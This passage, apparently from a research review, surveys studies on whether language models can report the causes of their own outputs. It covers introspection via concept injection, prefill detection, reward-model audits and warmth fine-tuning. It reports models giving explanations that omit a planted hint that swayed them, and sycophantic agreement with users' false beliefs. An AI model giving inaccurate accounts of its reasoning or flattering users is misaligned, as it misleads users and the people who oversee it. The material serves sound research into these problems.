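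Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Models apologised less often when the matching concept was injected than when an unrelated concept or none was, and the effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Injecting the matching concept after the reply, at the question about intention, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on activations from before the reply, which is direct evidence against Sarkar's general conclusion.

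*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) strengthened this evidence by replacing a model's stored activations with ones from another prompt. In one condition, the model chose its own topic and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from a message asking about a specific topic, such as haggis. The model then reported a prefill, because its stored activations no longer matched what it had written. Conversely, when the researchers had prefilled an answer, stored activations that matched its topic made the model less likely to report the prefill. It was enough to replace the activations after the answer was complete, so the replacement changed the report without changing the answer.

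Smaller models may not have this ability. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on 1,085 prompts, with and without an adversarial prefill. In one condition, a system prompt described the assistant as gullible and insecure, which should have made it more willing to accept that something was wrong. The Qwen models still denied tampering at least 99.9% of the time, whether or not there was a prefill.

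The bread experiment supports only a limited claim about intention. The "intention" that the model seems to check is its earlier prediction of what it would write next. A model can compare a word with that prediction without any information about why it made the prediction. The model's explanation about the short story was false, because the real cause was a researcher's edit.

A chatbot's explanation of its comforting sentence could similarly mix the two. "Yes, I meant to write that" might depend on its earlier activations, while "to reassure you" is a reason people commonly give. Both would sound sincere, so a user couldn't tell which part to trust.

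### Replications and criticism

Other researchers have found it easier to reproduce the result that models detect injected concepts than the result that they identify them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that a model could notice an injection without reliably identifying the concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and they came earlier in the answer than correct ones. Detection alone would be of little use for explaining behaviour, because a model might detect that something had influenced its reply but be unable to tell a wish to reassure from an instruction to be warm.

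Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent replication. Detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant, and the researchers concluded that the ability emerges largely in post-training.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that models detect injections but question whether this is self-knowledge. The model might represent the fact that its own state is unusual, or it might only be sensitive to irregularities and report them as it would report an odd sentence in the prompt. Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* don't rule out the second possibility, and one mechanism Lindsey suggests is a circuit that responds when activations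 differ from what the context would normally produce. Lindsey also favours several narrow circuits over one general ability to introspect as an explanation, partly because the bread experiment worked best in a different layer from the others.

Training can make detection far more reliable. Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to notice injections and reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with only 7 billion parameters to report unfamiliar concepts correctly. But such training may install a new mechanism for the task, as Singh and colleagues point out, so these results are weak evidence of what an ordinary chatbot's explanations depend on.

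### Whether the cause of an answer reaches the explanation

The bread experiment tested whether a model had planned a word. Someone who asks why the model wrote that word wants to know what caused it, and whether the same cause influenced the model's explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that the cause did influence the explanation.

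When a planted hint changes a model's answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the model may have composed the explanation from the question and the answer alone, or the hint may have affected the explanation without appearing in it. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to change something inside the model to tell them apart.

Eftekharizadeh's test keeps the answer fixed and edits the network's representation of the cause. If an expert's opinion in the prompt favoured option B, the researcher replaces the internal representation of "B" with that of another wrong option, say C. The explanation should then shift towards what the model would write if the expert had favoured C. It also has to shift more than it does after a control edit, which is made in the same way but carries no information about the option that the expert chose:

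specific effect = shift after the real edit − shift after the control edit

The control matters because almost any disturbance to a network changes its output. The two edits should also be about the same size, or the larger one may have more effect just because it is larger.

To apply the standard, Eftekharizadeh used 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh then tested three kinds of evidence that researchers commonly offer for a causal link.

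| Evidence for a link | What else could produce it | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the expert's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any fluent text | Random components of the same kind, from the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of random ones, below the required 2 |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option | Almost the same change (0.189, against 0.194) |
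| Activations reveal which option the expert chose, and editing that information changes the explanation | The editing method has an effect of its own | The same method, fitted to scrambled labels | In the strongest case, the control produced 61% to 76% of the effect |

The strongest case was Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh could recover the expert's choice from its activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.955). Erasing that information shifted the model's predictions at the start of the explanation by only 0.28% as much as actually changing the expert's choice did. Erasing a random direction with similar geometry had less effect, so a researcher who used only that control might have reported a causal link. The control with scrambled labels shows that most of the effect was unrelated to which option the expert chose.

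A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the criterion in one version of the test. But the real edits were about 3 times as large as one set of control edits and 12 times as large as the other, which could explain the difference.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments haven't established a causal link, but leaves open whether one exists. This caution seems right, since each edit in the main test affected a single position in the text. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so the explanation could have drawn on it directly, and an edit elsewhere might barely change it. The experiments also can't separate which option the expert chose from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, because changing the expert's choice changes both.

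These results are compatible with Lindsey's, because the models were much smaller than Opus 4.1 and using a planned word is different from using the cause of an answer. Lindsey's comparison with unrelated concepts also resembles the control that Eftekharizadeh asks for, since it tests whether it matters which concept is injected.

For the comforting chatbot, a researcher would leave "we'll get through this together" in place and replace the internal representation of a worried user with that of a calm one. If worry had shaped the chatbot's explanation, the edit should make it less likely to mention worry, and an unrelated edit of the same size should have less effect. The test would be difficult because the chatbot could also name the user's worry by rereading her message.

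### From activations back to training data

Researchers can also use activations to predict how training data will affect a model's traits. As Anthropic notes, models represent their own personality traits internally, and a vector for such a trait is called a persona vector. To find one for sycophancy, researchers can record a model's activations while it flatters users and while it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first. They can then measure how strongly the vector appears in a training set's answers. If it appears more strongly there than in the model's usual answers, training on that set will probably make the model more sycophantic.

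The researchers choose the trait in advance, so this is a narrower task than describing activations in words, which did not help observers in the CHIVE study. The developer of the comforting chatbot could look for a warmth vector in the same way and use it to find the training examples most likely to have made the model warm.

But the vector would pick out warm answers regardless of why they were in the data, so it couldn't show whether reassurance was the purpose of the habit or a side effect.

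Tracing the mechanism that detects injected concepts has the same limit. Models never encounter concept injection in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other reason. Anthropic compares it to feathers, which may have evolved to regulate temperature before birds used them to fly. A complete description of the circuit would show how it detects an injection, but not why it developed.

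A researcher might find that features for distress activate features for soothing language, which then make the word "together" more probable. Training could have produced this path whether it rewarded reassurance or only good advice. Even if a feature represented the user becoming calmer and guided the choice of words, it would be evidence that the model had a goal in that conversation, but not of what training rewarded.

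## Audits of preference data and reward models

To find out what training rewarded, researchers can examine the training signal itself. The table lists three ways to do this.

| Method | What a researcher needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Find which features of an answer predict raters' choices | Preference data | Whether answers with the feature won more often |
| Score pairs of answers that differ in one feature | A reward model | Whether the feature itself raises the score |
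| Compare checkpoints from before and after a training stage | Both checkpoints | Whether the behaviour became more common during that stage |

The developer of the comforting chatbot could use all three. If "we'll get through this together" was just as common before preference training as after it, that training didn't make the phrase common, however much raters liked it. If the phrase became more common, the preference data and the reward model could help explain why.

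### Working out what raters responded to

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, and a rater's choice doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, compare this to a student choosing Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that the student chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't include this common-sense knowledge, so it treats every difference it can represent as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

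*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which differences between responses predict raters' choices, without researchers having to decide in advance what to look for.

They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does.

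The features have no names yet, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then uses the description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they use a regression to test whether the feature predicts the raters' choices:

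P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)))

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and α is a constant. β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. The researchers also express β as a change in win rate, which is how much more often an answer should win when it has more of the feature than when the other answer does. At +10 percentage points, the answer with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time.

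Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets:

- Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from competing models
- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose answers for Anthropic
- PRISM, which collected conversations about values and contentious topics
- Community Alignment, in which raters from five countries chose among four answers
- Reddit, in which the answers are comments on the forum
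- PKU-SafeRLHF
- the preference data for Tülu 3

They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems, because the choices might have depended mainly on correctness. Requests for comfort or advice would normally have stayed in.

A few features predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.672 on the scale used in the CHIVE study, where guessing scores 0.5. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF.

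The low figure for HH-RLHF could matter for a habit like comforting people. The method uses only the answers, but whether sympathy is appropriate depends on what the user wrote. When the researchers gave a simpler predictor information about how each answer related to its prompt, its HH-RLHF score rose from 0.647 to 0.674, but most of the gap to the reward model remained.

Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices. GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This suggests that the features include things raters noticed, although Nisbett and Wilson's work is a reason not to assume that raters' explanations are accurate either.

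### Empathy, encouragement and informality

The datasets did not reveal a general preference for warmth. The table gives the results most relevant to the comforting sentence.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Generic emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
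| PRISM | Impersonal tone without first-person opinions | +5 |
| PRISM | First person, with personal experiences or opinions | +2 |
| HH-RLHF | Affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |

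The smaller numbers may be noise, since only 13 of the 23 features in PRISM and 12 of the 25 in Reddit significantly predicted choices. The feature descriptions are also imprecise. PRISM has another feature for avoiding personal opinions and using a neutral tone. Its description is almost the same as the one in the table, but its effect is −8 instead of +5. None of the descriptions mentions the word "we". Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading the underlying examples.

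To compare the datasets, the researchers used a model to look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. A critical stance helped comments on Reddit but hurt answers in Community Alignment. The explanation "people like warmth" is therefore too general to identify where a model's habit came from. A developer would need to know who chose the answers and what the alternatives were.

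Raters can only favour a feature that differs between the answers they compare. If every candidate reply to a worried user offered sympathy, the raters' choices couldn't have selected for it. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM and Community Alignment differed greatly in which features varied between answers, although both sets of raters had received the same instruction about what to discuss. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied in tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four answers to reflect different values, so they varied mostly in content. A developer who wanted to know whether raters favoured a comforting tone would probably learn more from data like PRISM's.

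A feature can also predict choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Judging by the examples, raters probably disliked the irrelevance of the advice rather than its environmentalism. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment.

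A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause raters' choices.

In one case, the researchers also checked that a reward model had learned a pattern in the choices. Users of Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, even when the other answer was unsafe. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of test cases, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, a newly trained reward model picked the safe answer in 46.2% of cases.

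### Agreement when the user is right and when the user is wrong

Researchers have studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or side with them, more than comforting language. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as one of the sources for the common explanation that models flatter users because raters reward validating answers.

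Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, extended the idea to personal advice. One behaviour they measured was emotional validation, or language that reassures the user and offers empathy without criticism. GPT-4o told someone anxious about an unanswered text that this was "completely understandable" and that they were not alone. A person answering the same question suggested that the user think of the times they had been unable to reply straight away. Emotional validation appeared in 76% of the answers from eight models and 22% of the human answers.

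Cheng and colleagues also examined preference datasets and found that the preferred answers to requests for personal advice contained more emotional validation. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Cheng and others found small differences of the same kind in four datasets.

These results can be consistent with the negative figure for empathy in Community Alignment. Many of Movva's features contrast comfort with practical advice, but in Cheng's study an answer can offer both and still count as validating. The warmer reply in Lambert's example also offers both.

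Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated agreement from quality by assessing whether the user was right. They used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets in which users made claims. The model classified each claim, for instance as valid, invalid or contested, and scored each answer from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. On 299 test cases, its judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the researchers' majority judgment 92% of the time.

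The researchers then calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

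The overall gaps are small, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When the user is right, an answer that agrees is also correct, so raters who only want accuracy will appear to prefer agreement. The last column is more informative because it covers cases where an accurate answer would have to disagree. In those cases, the preference for agreement mostly disappears or reverses in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but grows in Chatbot Arena.

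Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the raters' task. People on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to imagine that they had written the requests. If this explains the difference, people may be more likely to reward being told they are right when they are rating answers to their own messages, which is close to what "to reassure you" implies. However, the two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways.

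The researchers conclude that a broad preference for flattery doesn't explain sycophancy well. But they add that if a dataset is full of valid claims, raters could favor agreement for a good reason, and a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to reward agreement itself, even though it was only a side effect of those choices.

### Scoring matched answers

A reward model's scores don't always match raters' choices. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in four preference datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. The answer marked as preferred got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. A developer who has audited the preference data therefore still needs to test the reward model.

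The fixed-answer comparison described earlier does this by adding a sentence to an answer and measuring the change in its score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a similar design to test for agreement with the user. The prompt contains a question and the words "I think the answer is", followed by a suggestion. The reward model then scores two short answers with the same wording, except that one gives the user's suggestion and the other gives a different answer.

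The study measured how often reward models that favoured the correct answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. The table gives these percentages for four sets of questions.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC (maths) | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
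| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 30.5 |

All five reward models gave some weight to the user's opinion, but the amount varied greatly. The larger Skywork-Qwen model switched less often than the smaller one on every set. But the two Llama models are the same size, and AllenAI's switched more often on every set, so size isn't the only factor. An audit of one reward model is therefore weak evidence about another, and a user usually can't find out which one a company used.

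The researchers also tried to remove the bias by cancelling the direction in each reward model's activations that separates agreement from disagreement. This had inconsistent effects. Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate on BigBench fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate on the maths questions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

Such short answers are easy to match, but they don't resemble what a chatbot writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used more natural answers. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. For a substantial share of prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. The share varied with the subject and how the user applied pressure, and was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?"

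Using natural answers makes it harder to isolate the effect of agreement, because an answer that agrees may also be shorter, simpler or more fluent than one that explains a mistake. The researchers compared the highest scores as well as the averages, which is useful because reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring answers. Training could make a model agree more often if a few answers that agreed scored exceptionally high, even if most scored poorly.

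Both designs are also sensitive to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes small edits that reverse a reward model's preference without changing the substance of either answer. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred the statement that the Declaration of Independence was signed on 2 August 1776 to the answer "July 4, 1776". The preference reversed after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the wrong one. The researchers designed their edits to cause reversals, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. But they are a good reason to test a comforting sentence in several wordings before concluding that a reward model favours comfort.

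### Why models overuse words like "delve"

Researchers can compare checkpoints without preference data or a reward model. Juzek and Ward used this method to study why chatbots overuse certain words in scientific English, such as "delve" and "intricate". Their first paper on the subject, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (December 2024), did not establish the cause. It found some overlap between people's preferences and the models' word choices in a small sample, and did not confirm a popular theory that the words came from the dialects of English spoken by raters in Africa and elsewhere.

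In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The Base version had only been pretrained, while the Instruct version had also been trained on human preferences, among other things. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, producing more than two million words.

The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. All but one of the 814 words were also more common in the Instruct version's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The largest percentage increases call for some caution, because 0.6 uses per million is only one or two uses in the Base version's entire text. "Radar" rose by about 2,600%, apparently because a few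 of the abstracts were about radar.

This comparison shows that the words became more common between the two checkpoints, but several kinds of training took place in between. Juzek and Ward attribute the change to human preferences by elimination, because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning, safety training or training to use tools produces such words. Comparing checkpoints from immediately before and after preference training would give stronger evidence, and the authors mention newer open models, such as OLMo, as good candidates for further work.

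They then tested whether people prefer text containing these words. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of 21 notorious words such as "delve", which readers might recognise as a sign of AI. They gave every remaining word a score:

score of a word = percentage increase from Base to Instruct / 1,000

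"Nuanced", for example, scores about 8.3. They added up the word scores in each version and chose 30 pairs with similar lengths but very different totals. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often recruit raters in poorer countries where English is widely used. They asked participants which version of each abstract they preferred. Excluding 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

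Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Their second analysis accounts for these repeated ratings but tests whether the preference differs from 0% instead of 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. A result at least that far from 50% would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

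In the simplified model of training used earlier, the measured preference is also too small to explain how much more common "nuanced" became. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points. With η = 10, that gap would make the favoured version about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other one, but "nuanced" became about 84 times as common. Juzek and Ward suggest that slight preferences become entrenched at scale, and real training may amplify them more than the simplified model does, especially over several rounds. Professional raters may also have stronger preferences, or another part of the training may have contributed.

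"Nuanced" itself doesn't fit the explanation well. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained the word, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest people may have started to notice the word and dislike it, as happened with "delve", but say this needs more data. If they are right, participants in 2025 can't tell us exactly what raters preferred when Llama was trained.

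Even if raters showed a clear preference, the reason for it would still be uncertain. Juzek and Ward consider the raters' age, location and dialect as possible reasons. They also suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Raters would then have rewarded those words for seeming careful, whether or not they made the text more precise. The high-scoring versions may also have differed in sentence structure or style. The researchers looked for such differences but couldn't rule them out.

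### What developers say they want

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. *The many masks LLMs wear*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls the constitution "an in-depth description of the personality Anthropic wants Claude to exhibit".

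Such a document can show that a developer intended its model to be warm, but not that the reward favoured warmth. Researchers can also use it to identify which features to look for in the preference data and the reward model.

Developers can convey their intentions to the reward through the people who rate answers. When OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired 40 contractors to rank answers by how well they followed its guidelines for an assistant. But contractors can overlook a guideline, or reward something that no guideline mentions. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o because of its sycophancy, which OpenAI presumably hadn't intended. Cheng and colleagues cite this case as an example of the risk.

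Published intentions are even weaker evidence when they match a model's own explanation, because the model may have learned both from the same text. Anthropic has used character training to give Claude a description of itself, with statements such as "I have a deep commitment to being good". A model trained on similar statements about warmth could repeat them when someone asks why it comforted a user, even if its warmth came mainly from training on forum threads or a reward for good advice.

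A researcher could learn more from a habit whose documented purpose differs from its cause in training. Suppose a company's guidelines ask for short answers to save users time, but an audit finds that the model's answers became short because the reward model penalised length for an unrelated reason. If the model attributes its brevity to saving users time, it is probably repeating the guidelines. If it correctly mentions the penalty, and no document in its training data describes that penalty, the information must have come from somewhere else.

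## Experiments that retrain the model

An audit can show that a reward model gives comforting answers higher scores, but not how much those scores changed the chatbot. To measure that, a researcher can retrain the chatbot without the extra score for comfort and compare the two versions. This is the most direct counterfactual test of where the behaviour came from, because it changes the suspected cause itself. Researchers who deliberately train a behaviour into a model also control the training, but they already know the cause and are testing whether the model can report it.

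The comparison is easy to misread when a habit has more than one cause. In the simplified model of training used earlier, suppose the real reward gave 1 point for help and 1 point for reassurance. The table shows how common reassurance would be after four training runs that start from the same mix of answers, each with η = 1.

| What the reward favours | Reassuring answers after training |
|---|---|
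| Help and reassurance | 73% |
| Help only | 49% |
| Reassurance only | 64% |
| Neither | 40% |

Without the reward for reassurance, about half the answers (49%) would still be reassuring, because reassurance tends to accompany help. The reward raises that share to 73%, so the habit persisting without it would not mean that the reward had no effect.

For a fair comparison, both models have to start from the same checkpoint and receive the same number of updates at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They should also see the same prompts in the same order. The researcher should replace each comforting reply with a neutral one of similar length, because deleting the comforting replies would leave one model with less training data. Because training involves some randomness, the researcher should also train several copies of each version to see how much copies of the same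 version differ.

Outsiders can seldom run these experiments on a commercial chatbot, because they don't have its training data, preference data, reward model or earlier checkpoints. Some companies let customers fine-tune a finished model, but that only lets them add a new training signal, not remove one the company used.

### Training five models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher added such a signal to finished models. They started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection called ShareGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The instructions, printed in the July 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, call for reassurance,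 validation of the user's feelings and an inclusive "we".

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers and had GPT-4o grade the responses. The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of questions.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
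|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.43 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The article's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, more than the average for any of the four sets.

In other versions of the questions, the user also stated a false belief, for example that London is the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness but stated no belief, the gap widened similarly, from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. In the article's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm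 model sympathises and agrees.

The researchers chose training replies that would make the models sound reassuring. The errors were an unintended side effect. If a warm model explained a wrong answer by saying that it had agreed "to support you", it would be giving a purpose to an error that the training was never meant to encourage. The explanation would sound right because the rest of the reply did come from training for support.

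Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

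The most important control used a cold version of the same data. GPT-4o rewrote the replies to be concise and neutral, with instructions to remove every "we", "us" and "together". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on these replies. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

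Even in this comparison, the researchers couldn't hold everything else fixed. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't disclose GPT-4o's learning rate and lets customers adjust it only by a multiplier. The researchers used a multiplier of 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was less stable. The cold replies also differ from the originals in more than warmth. Training on direct answers might itself improve accuracy, which would make the warm models look worse by comparison.

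### A control with the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment had no control in which models trained on the original replies. Without one, a loss of accuracy might come from the conversations rather than the warmth. They rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and made three versions:

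- No-tone data, with the original replies
- Warm data, with replies rewritten using the warmth instructions of Ibrahim and colleagues
- Adaptive data, with replies rewritten in a tone that suited the request, such as direct for maths and warm for personal problems

They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version, using the same settings throughout. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems each model solved.

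| Model | Before training | No-tone data | Warm data | Adaptive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Llama's score fell by 14 points after training on replies that had not been made warmer, so fine-tuning on these conversations was enough to lower it. The score rose slightly after training on warm replies. DeepSeek lost 23 points after training on warm replies and 27 after training on the replies that had not been made warmer. A researcher who compared only the original and warm models could therefore wrongly blame warmth for the 23-point loss.

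Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT conversations often run to many turns, while most of the tests consist of a single question. A model that adapts to the conversations may get worse at the tests, regardless of tone.

Some of Llama's fall to 0.25 could reflect how it laid out its answers rather than a loss of mathematical ability. The test required a bare number in a fixed format, and simply adding the warmth instructions to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 0.39 to 0.646. The researchers suggest that the detailed prompt helped Llama organise its reasoning. Qwen3's GSM8K score did not fall after training on the no-tone data, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

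Ibrahim and colleagues had found no harm from warmth on GSM8K. They did find harm on other question sets, three of which appear in both studies. The next table shows the warm model's score minus the no-tone model's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the warm model did worse.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 | +3 | +1 |
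| TriviaQA | −4 | −4 | +9 |
| MedQA | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Warmth did not consistently reduce accuracy here, and with 500 TriviaQA questions a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. But Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the models in the earlier study answered freely. A multiple-choice format gives a model less opportunity to soften a correction or go along with the user.

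### How far the two studies conflict

Only Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. It was the one model whose MMLU score fell in the earlier experiment, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore include general damage from fine-tuning, as Shi and colleagues suspect. Such damage is less likely to explain the results for the three larger models that were also fine-tuned on cold versions of the same conversations, because that training did them little harm.

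The later study also trained its models on more data. It made one pass through 15,870 conversations, about five times as many as the earlier study processed in two passes through 1,617. It also used twice the learning rate for the open models. More training on mismatched data would probably cause more distribution shift.

In one study, the no-tone replies are ChatGPT's originals but GPT-4o wrote the warm ones, so any other improvement GPT-4o made would count in favour of warmth. The other study's cold control avoids this problem because GPT-4o rewrote both sets of replies, but it doesn't show what an ordinary tone would have done. Comparing the warm and cold rewrites with a neutral one, also by GPT-4o, would separate the effect of warmth from the effects of rewriting and fine-tuning.

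The reply hardly tests the finding about false beliefs, because its sycophancy test uses opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, not factual mistakes. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already chose the user's opinion more than 93% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The study does provide some evidence against the effect of sadness. When the researchers added emotional sentences to TriviaQA questions, the original Llama lost 4 points and a warm version lost 5, while the original DeepSeek lost 4 and a warm version lost only 1.

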